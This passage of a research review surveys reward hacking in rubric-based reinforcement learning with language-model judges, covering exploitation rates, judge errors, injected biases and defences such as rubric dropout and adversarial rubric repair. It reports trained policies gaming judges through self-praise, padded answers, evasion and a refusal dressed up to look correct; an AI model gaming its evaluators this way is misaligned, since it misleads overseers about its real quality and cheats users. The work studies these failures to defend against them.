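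A flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never writes anything that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore measures, before training, both how often the judge accepts each kind of bad response and how often the starting policy produces it. Testing the judge alone gives only the first rate.

Ordinary test accuracy can also point a developer towards the wrong judge. Yu and colleagues work on questions about images. Where they can, they have a language model extract a value from the response and a program compare it with the right answer, and they leave the remaining criteria to a judge. They tested this system on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, including some that never gave a final answer and some designed to fool the judge:

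| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrongly credited, no final answer | Wrongly credited, designed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Judge can see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Right answer not hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No fixed checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The version without fixed checks looks best on ordinary responses, but it gives more undeserved credit to bad ones. The differences are modest, and even the default setup credits 18% of the criteria in responses designed to fool it.

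A policy can find the judge's weaknesses without being shown them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it began imitating wording that the judge favoured, which was easier than doing more precise work. The rise looked just like real improvement to anyone who saw only the scores.

### Two training judges and a panel

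In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this exploitation develops during training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each field. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was not used for training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

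Each question had its own rubric, made up mostly of things to include, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,n\,r}{\sum w\,n}$$

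Here $E_t$ is the exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$, and both sums run over every criterion of every question. For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $n$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it as unmet and 0 otherwise. If three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 are newly credited and all three reference judges reject only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. Counting only new credit excludes what the policy could already do, and requiring a unanimous rejection keeps the estimate conservative.

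| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the policy's apparent gains. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

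Some of the rise may come from noise in the judge's grading rather than exploitation. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, few real gains remain, so random changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the new credit. But the policy does seem to have got worse. Its score on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

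A stronger judge is therefore an effective defence, though a more expensive one. Its advantage was much less obvious in a static comparison with human experts. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, the weak judge had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria) of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, only about four to six points higher, but models exploited the weak judge roughly three times as much.

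The strong judge also agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, at 79.4 to 81.3. Some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of field and judge only once, so the differences between runs may be partly due to chance.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

To find out what the training judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a judge had credited a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why each mistake had happened. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of failure, and a smaller model assigned each case to one. The illustrations here are invented:

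| Failure | Illustration | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | The criterion asks for rest and a warning sign to watch for, and the response mentions only rest | 36.0% |
| Treats something unstated as stated | The criterion asks for a statement that antibiotics won't help, and the response says only that the illness is viral | 34.6% |
| Matches too loosely | The criterion asks for the dose for a child, and the response discusses dosage in general | 29.4% |

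The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training or between fields. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures are inherent in checking rubrics rather than particular to one model. But their method may have contributed to the similarity. They instructed GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each mistake, which would make failures in different fields look more alike.

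### Adding a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell when hacking starts, because a judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of the responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this easier by adding a known bias. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against its rubric and another checks for a particular feature, such as praise for the response itself. The policy's reward is

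$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers record both scores, so they can see when the biased score pulls away from the other. They date the start of hacking to the point where this gap is large and the feature is common among the highest-scoring responses. Since any definition of "large" and "common" is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent date.

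They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. They gave the bonus for particular words, a fixed format, a warm tone (mainly kind or reassuring closing phrases) or self-praise, with one bias per run. The task scores come from IFBench for the policies trained on VerInstruct and from HealthBench for the others:

| Training data | Bonus for | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Task score |
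|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Nothing | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Nothing | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

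Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three biases on VerInstruct therefore left it worse than it started, as did self-praise on HealthBench. With the other two biases on HealthBench, the model kept some of its improvement.

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if successful responses had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. In both datasets, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues think that training reinforces a feature with a high ratio along with good work, so the feature becomes common enough for the policy to discover the bonus.

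That is plausible, but there are only three runs per dataset, and how often the untrained model uses the feature may matter as much as whether the feature correlates with success. No hacking appeared in two settings, a warm tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench, and the researchers suspect this is because the untrained model rarely used those features.

Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread.

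Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. A 400-step trial run would have shown no hacking in either self-praise setting. Testing on a general benchmark could also have failed to reveal it. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bonus.

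The added bonus is large and easy to earn, so the dates are weak evidence of how soon hacking would start with an ordinary judge. The "unbiased" judge is also a language model with biases of its own.

### Judges that reason before deciding

Letting a judge reason before it scores might help if its mistakes come from deciding too hastily. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and smaller Qwen judges trained to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges score a response immediately, while others write out their reasoning first. The researchers trained policies with each judge, then scored the results with the reference judge.

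All the judges that scored immediately led to severe reward hacking. Larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed it and allowed a higher peak. Rubrics written by the reference judge didn't prevent it either, although they raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 (out of 100).

The policies trained with the reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from the reference judge. But when the researchers read the responses of one of the strongest policies, they found that it had learned to mislead that judge by declining to do the task and adding text that made the refusal look correct. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected, and rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the pattern didn't help. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as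 the judge, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3.

Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set again failed to predict training outcomes. A four-billion-parameter reasoning judge with an agreement of 85.9 produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. Another reasoning judge of the same size, with an agreement of 85.1, had never learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, and its policies showed the ordinary kind of reward hacking. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first had higher agreement than either, but its policies showed the same kind of hacking.

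The reference judge in this experiment, gpt-oss-120b, was also the strong training judge for Mahmoud and colleagues. It resisted exploitation fairly well there but could still be fooled under other conditions. A panel of models from several companies should be harder to mislead than a single model, but GPT-4.1 was also fooled, even though no policy had trained against it. People therefore need to read some of the responses even when a reference judge's scores are rising.

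Training with a judge doesn't always go this badly. *How2Everything* (2026) uses its own judge to train three models on how-to instructions for 1,000 training steps. Their scores rose by 10 to 13 points with that judge, 9 to 11 with GPT-5, and 7 to 9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the measured improvement held up with outside judges.

### Stopping before the decline

When real quality peaks and then falls, a developer can avoid much of the damage by stopping training near the peak. The training judge's scores can't be used to find the peak because they keep rising. A reference panel can show it but is expensive to run throughout training.

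Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each question. Then they measure how likely the policy would be to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\,\right]$$

Here $o$ is a response to question $x$, $C$ is the rubric, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it would with it. When the gap stops closing, training is probably no longer teaching the policy to meet the rubric.

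In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97), and its best point was within 100 steps of the panel's. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have given a panel reward at most 0.13% below its highest value. Choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest would have given one 0.45–1.81% below, which is still a small loss.

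The signal only helps a developer decide when to stop training. Even the best checkpoint trained with the weak judge scored well below the model trained with the strong judge on HealthBench. The signal also depends on the policy being able to follow the rubric when given it, as these policies could. With the rubric, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, higher than any trained version scored without it.

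Wang and colleagues instead had an agent search the training logs for signs of hacking. The agent compares early and late responses, suggests what shortcut the policy might be using, and writes small programs to measure it. Without access to the unbiased score, the agent's best version found hacking in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at sampled steps one at a time missed it in three runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, these results don't show how often the agent would flag a healthy run.

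### Dropping criteria at random

Another defence is to vary the rubric, so that exploiting the judge's mistakes on one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step. It scores all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

Let $\delta_k$ be how far a response's verdict on criterion $k$ lies above or below the group's average, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of being dropped, the response's lead over the group, before scaling, has

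$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

Suppose every weight is 1 and $f$ is 0.5. One response leads by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. Under dropout, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and only 0.16 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow advantage much noisier. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

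They trained Qwen models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. HealthBench-Hard tested the medical policies and ResearchQA the scientific ones. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Test and policy size | No dropout, best | No dropout, late | 50% dropout, best | 50% dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
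| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy lost 21.5 points after its peak without dropout and 16.4 with it. In every row, the best checkpoint without dropout beats the late average with it, so stopping at that checkpoint would have helped more than dropout, though a developer would need some way to find it. None of these studies combined dropout with the self-internalization gap.

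The gains are also less certain than the table suggests, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The exception is the four-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which they ran twice. The table shows the run with a late score of 26.2, three points above the run without dropout. The other run scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. Given that much variation, their finding that 60% dropout was slightly harmful (a late score of 27.7 against 28.2) may also be due to chance.

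Overlapping criteria weaken the method because a shortcut can still earn a reward through a near-copy of a dropped criterion. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised scores late in training by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs.

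### What carries over to error rubrics

None of these experiments trained a policy with an error rubric, so applying their results to one requires some inference. The main difference is that a policy trained with an error rubric benefits when the judge misses an error. Most of the criteria in these studies describe something to include, so the policy benefits when the judge wrongly decides that a criterion is met. In an error rubric, that mistake is a false alarm and fails the trace.

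This makes it hard to predict how the same judges would behave with an error rubric. At the end of the largest medical run without dropout, GPT-4o-mini credited 41.5% of criteria against the reference judge's verdict and wrongly rejected only 2.5%. It may tend to say that any criterion applies, or it may tend to favor the response. Both tendencies would produce the same verdicts on criteria about included content. With an error rubric, the first would produce false alarms, while the second would produce missed errors, which the policy can exploit. Claude flagged more errors, rightly and wrongly, when Weir and colleagues gave it an error rubric, which fits the first explanation, but no policy had yet trained against it. False alarms could also do harm, since a judge that matches too loosely could teach the policy to avoid a sound method.

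The closest evidence on missed errors comes from mathematics. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trains small policies with judges that have no answer key. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear improvement in accuracy with one such judge, but gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) when an answer key determined the rewards. In one example, the judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A smaller policy showed no clear gain with either reward, so its failure can't be attributed to the judge.

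*ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies exploiting judges that assess the steps of a solution. When part of the reward depended on the average step score, the policy split simple operations into many easy steps. That shouldn't help under the any-item rule, because extra steps can't make up for an error, and they give the judge more chances to find one. A policy is more likely to gain from leaving steps out, and the responses in Weir and colleagues' experiment did become shorter. Missing steps were also among the errors that were hardest for GPT-4.1 to detect in reasoning about software security.

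In another case, the policy attempted the problem and then appended a different, already solved problem, and the judge gave the response full reward. Compressing the trace might make this trick more effective against an error rubric, because the compressing model might take the appended solution's answer as the final one and remove the failed attempt as irrelevant.

A stronger judge seems the defence most likely to carry over, provided that developers choose one that misses few errors in deliberately flawed traces. Fixed checks should also help with some items, since a program could have caught the wrong sum. The self-internalization gap looks less promising, because a model can usually include the things it sees on a list, but a warning about an error may not help if the model can't recognise that error in its own work.

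Dropout would also work differently, because removing an item from an error rubric lets through every trace whose only flaw is that error. Take the earlier example of a rubric with 20 items and a judge that catches 80% of real errors and wrongly applies 5% of the other items. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, the results are:

| Trace | Chance of passing, full rubric | Chance of passing, half the items dropped |
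|---|---|---|
| No errors | 36% | 60% |
| One error | 8% | 37% |

Dropout might make a shortcut less dependable, but under the any-item rule it also makes the judge pass more than four times as many traces with an error. The judge rejects fewer sound traces, but the difference between the pass rates for sound and flawed traces, which is the signal that reaches the policy before scaling, falls from 28 percentage points to 23.

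The exploitation rate could be adapted to measure hacking directly. At each checkpoint, a reference panel would examine the policy's passing traces on problems where its earlier traces failed, and count how many still contain an error from the list. That would show whether the policy was making fewer errors or just making errors that the judge misses.

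## How models exploit what the rubric leaves out

When a rubric omits something that matters, a policy can earn a higher reward for worse work even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the rubric for a medical reply lists ten facts to include but has no item about false statements. A reply with all ten facts and three dangerous errors then gets full marks. A better judge can't fix this, because the rubric doesn't penalize the errors.

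### Higher scores for worse replies

The second half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines this kind of failure. Mahmoud and colleagues collected replies to 500 questions from the original model and from the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge. The three reference judges compared the replies with and without each question's rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

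When they judged without the rubric, they also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

The trained model's replies were more complete but worse in every other way. They also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

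Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the content of the rubrics was responsible. They had a language model classify about 13,000 rubric items and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based credit that the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of absence-based credit fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and they didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

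The size of the drop in quality also depends on the judges' instructions. Judges without a rubric were told to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply. A longer reply would therefore lose points for correctness even if the proportion of false claims were no higher than in a shorter one. This seems to be roughly what happened, since replies to a given question that earned more presence-based credit contained more false claims, but in nearly the same proportion. The comparison also involved no people.

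The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics, but this test used the same trained model, so it doesn't show that training on such rubrics would help.

Judge errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.4 scored overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 lower with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The strong judge more than halved the decline in both fields, but even in science, the policy trained with it won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original model.

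### Saying more or saying less

When a rubric lists things to include, a policy can gain credit by adding text and is unlikely to lose credit. An error rubric favors shorter responses, because each added step is another chance to make a listed error. If each step has a 2% chance of containing one, a perfect judge passes 82% of ten-step traces but only 45% of forty-step ones. This may be why responses became shorter in Weir and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

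A policy can also satisfy an error rubric by making a mistake that isn't on the list. Take the earlier problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 600 that are divisible by both 6 and 10, and suppose the policy writes three traces:

- A sound trace finds the least common multiple, 30, divides 600 by it and answers 20.
- An evasive trace remarks that the count depends on how the two conditions interact, and stops there.
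- A trace with a new error finds the 20 multiples of 30, then subtracts the 10 multiples of 60 because it has supposedly counted them twice, and answers 10.

The error rubric has an item about multiplying two divisors that share a factor, but none about subtracting numbers that weren't counted twice. The presence-based rubric asks for the least common multiple, the division and a final count. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the rewards are:

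| Trace | Presence-based rubric | Error rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evasive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a fourth trace makes the listed mistake and multiplies 6 by 10. Under the error rubric, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives each of the first three traces an advantage of +0.58 and the last one −1.73. Training discourages the listed mistake but doesn't favor traces that solve the problem over traces that avoid it.

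This example is more severe than a typical case. If the policy was already evading questions when the developer collected its failures, the rubric would probably include an item for evasion. The danger is greater when the policy starts evading questions only after training begins.

### Using both kinds of criteria

The last column of the table suggests combining the two rubrics. A developer could multiply the scores:

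$$r = c \times h$$

where $c$ is the share of required content that the response includes, and $h$ is 1 if it contains no listed error and 0 otherwise. Multiplying works better here than averaging. With an average, an evasive response that includes nothing and a complete response with a catastrophic error would both get 0.5, whereas both get 0 from the product.

The combination still rewards the new error. It also restores the incentive to add text, although every addition now risks a penalty. Experiments would be needed to show how much text a policy would learn to add.

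The existing evidence is indirect. Xie and colleagues, who also used an answer key, got only slightly better results with recommended steps, pitfalls and bonuses together than with pitfalls alone. In Tian and colleagues' experiment with video scripts, adding criteria for both desirable qualities and observed flaws did slightly worse than adding only the criteria for flaws. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained medical models on a rubric with three criteria that reward the right decision, accurate use of the evidence and relevance, and three that penalise unsupported claims, overstatement and missing or generic explanations. They didn't test the two sets of criteria separately.

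None of these studies compares a full error rubric with and without presence-based criteria on a task that has no answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues list adding negative criteria as a next step.

### How a taxonomy goes stale

An error taxonomy lists the mistakes an earlier policy made. If training works, those mistakes become rare, and a growing share of the remaining mistakes are not on the list.

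Suppose that at the start, 20 of every 100 traces are sound, 70 contain a listed error and 10 contain only unlisted errors. A perfect judge passes 30 of them. If training makes both kinds of passing trace more common in the same proportion, it ends with about 67 sound traces and 33 with unlisted errors. In general, accuracy stops at

$$\frac{p}{p+u}$$

where $p$ is the initial share of sound traces and $u$ is the initial share with only unlisted errors. The judge's specificity meanwhile falls from 88% to zero. It passes everything, so learning stops.

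The policy may also develop new errors, for example because it starts attempting longer solutions. Weir and colleagues drew their training rubrics from failures the policy made before reinforcement learning, so those rubrics couldn't include errors that first appeared later.

### Finding new criteria during training

The obvious remedy is to revise the rubric while the policy trains. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this at every training step by comparing responses. They start with human-written rubrics, which have about 10 criteria per prompt for general requests and 18 for scientific ones. Each step then works as follows:

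1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a comparison model writes another eight. The comparison model is either the original model or a slightly earlier version of the policy.
2. A language model, o3-mini, looks at pairs with one response from each model. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights.
3. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
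4. The judge scores the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In one example, the prompt is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses include this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both get full marks. Comparing them could produce a criterion that credits the useful addition, or one that credits leaving out unnecessary detail. The new criteria always have positive weights, but some reward avoidance, such as one that gives credit for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

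Rezaei and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the general requests for the first three tests in this table, and on the scientific questions for GPQA-Diamond:

| Rubric | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
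| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (earlier policy) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

The human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but did not change the length-adjusted win rate. This is consistent with the idea that listing things to include teaches a model to write longer answers. The criteria derived from pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points, much less than they raised the ordinary one. On GPQA-Diamond, the best result beat the human-written rubrics by only about four questions.

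Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for filling gaps. Let $g_U$ be the update to the policy that a complete rubric would produce and $g_R$ the update from the existing one. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le C\,W$$

where $W$ is the total weight of the missing criteria and $C$ measures how strongly the policy responds to changes in its parameters. This is a worst case. A missing criterion that every response already meets does no harm.

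The any-item rule has no weights, but the same argument gives a limit of $C\sqrt{u(1-u)}$, where $u$ now stands for the current share of traces with only unlisted errors. In the example above, $u$ rises from 10% to 33%, so for a given $C$ the limit rises from $0.30\,C$ to $0.47\,C$.

Comparing responses requires no answer key, which makes this approach attractive for non-verifiable tasks. But a comparison only shows that two responses differ, so the model must still decide which difference matters and which response is right. On a hard problem, it may mislabel a correct step as a new error.

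### When every response passes

A rubric can also become less useful once the policy has learned to satisfy it. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, updates its criteria as the policy changes and favours those that best distinguish the policy's current attempts. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, argue that new criteria aren't enough if the prompt is too easy. They show a tutor model two of the policy's responses. If the tutor can't tell which is better, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric.

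With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, this method averaged 51.96 on three instruction-following benchmarks. Changing only the rubric gave 51.04, and leaving both unchanged gave 50.51. The standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3, but they cover only repeated evaluations of the same policy, not repeated training runs.

Harder prompts could help an error rubric by bringing out mistakes that easy prompts don't. It is less clear how to make a mathematics problem harder by adding a requirement, because the new requirement may change the answer or make the problem impossible.

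### Whether the final rubric is enough

If revising the rubric mainly produces a better list of errors, a developer could revise it once and train later policies on the finished rubric. Two studies tested this and got different results.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, keep a memory of the policy's failures and of earlier changes to the rubric. At each training step, one model diagnoses the policy's responses, looking for reward hacking and flaws in the rubric, and another summarises the diagnoses. Before changing anything, the system retrieves the last four summaries and searches for similar problems from earlier in training. It can then add, delete, merge, split, reword or reweight criteria. They compared four ways of using a single rubric for all prompts:

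| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised without the memory | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final version, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| Revised with the memory | 41.2 | 35.5 |

The final version of the rubric kept nearly all of the gain. Revising it without the memory had almost no effect, so frequent changes alone don't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues warn that a finished rubric may not suit a different model, because that model can have different weaknesses.

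Fan and Yoon revise rubrics between stages of training. They first give more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails often. Criterion $k$ in group $g$ has weight

$$w_k = \omega\,e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

where $\omega$ is its original weight, $L_g$ is the policy's failure rate on the group, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate over all groups, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Limits on $\tau_g$ stop a minor criterion from overtaking an essential one.

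A model then rewords criteria that have proved ambiguous. For example, a reply can earn credit for "considers the patient's location" by noting that guidelines differ between regions, but not for "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept a new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate responses and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. Without these checks, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

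The full method raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 8.8 to 13.0. A new policy trained on the final rubric reached only 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO, although those two runs may differ in more than the rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria emphasised late in training may be a poor guide for a policy that is just starting. They ran each setting only once.

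The conflict may arise because the two methods change different things. AMARIS can add requirements that were missing at the start, which should help any policy that lacks them. MetaRubric keeps the original requirements and shifts weight towards the errors that remain, which suits the policy making those errors.

An error rubric under the any-item rule has no weights to adjust, so revising it would look more like AMARIS. A developer could add new errors and keep the old ones, so the list would suit both early and late policies. But each new item adds another chance of a false alarm, and the developer would eventually have to remove some old items.

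### Attacking the rubric before training

Revision during training usually starts after the policy has found a gap. *Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), looks for gaps beforehand by having a model attack the rubric. In one example, the question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the response says Paris. A response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The method, RubricArmor, closes such gaps in rounds:

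1. An attacking model writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion and still be bad, and names the defect.
2. The judge applies the rubric. If the response gets full marks, a separate quality check decides whether the defect is really there and serious.
3. If it is, a repairing model revises the rubric, using a record of earlier attacks so that it doesn't undo earlier repairs.
4. The judge scores the bad response again. The revision stands only if the response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

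The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. To measure the rubrics' quality, the researchers used them to score pairs of responses where the better one was known. Rubrics written directly from the question gave the better response the higher score 70.1% of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The best competing method reached 74.0%.

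Two reduced versions of the method show which parts matter. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects and wrote no response. It was 72.8% when the attacker wrote responses that satisfied the rubric but weren't deliberately bad, and no quality check followed. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria each on one benchmark, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

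The improvement in training was smaller. The researchers trained three Qwen policies on 2,000 requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the repaired rubrics beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

A single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled every role except judge, so a defect it can't detect could survive the attack, the quality check and the review. The procedure also tests each revision only on a bad response. That would be a serious gap for an error rubric, because one overly broad item can cause sound traces to fail.

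The approach could otherwise suit error rubrics well. An attacker could plant an error in a sound trace and see whether any rubric item catches it. If none does, the developer could revise the rubric and run it on the original trace to check for false alarms.

### Checking the rubric for faults

A developer can also inspect the rubric itself. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, present RIFT, a taxonomy of the ways rubrics fail. They developed it from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics, adding and redefining categories until new rubrics stopped revealing new faults. It has nine kinds of fault. The examples in this table are invented and show what each might look like in an error rubric for mathematics:

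| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Uses vague terms without explaining them | "The reasoning is careless" |
| Ungrounded verification | Requires a check without the facts needed to make it | "Misstates the theorem", without giving the theorem |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements | "Drops a sign and misreads the diagram" |
| Missing criteria | Omits a requirement of the task | No item covers a trace that gives no answer |
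| Rigid | Demands more than the task does | "Doesn't use induction" |
| Redundant | Checks the same thing twice | "Drops a minus sign" and "makes a sign error" |
| Hackable | Lets poor work get full marks | An empty trace passes every item |
| Misaligned | Has the wrong aim or a false assumption | "Fails to count 1 as a prime" |
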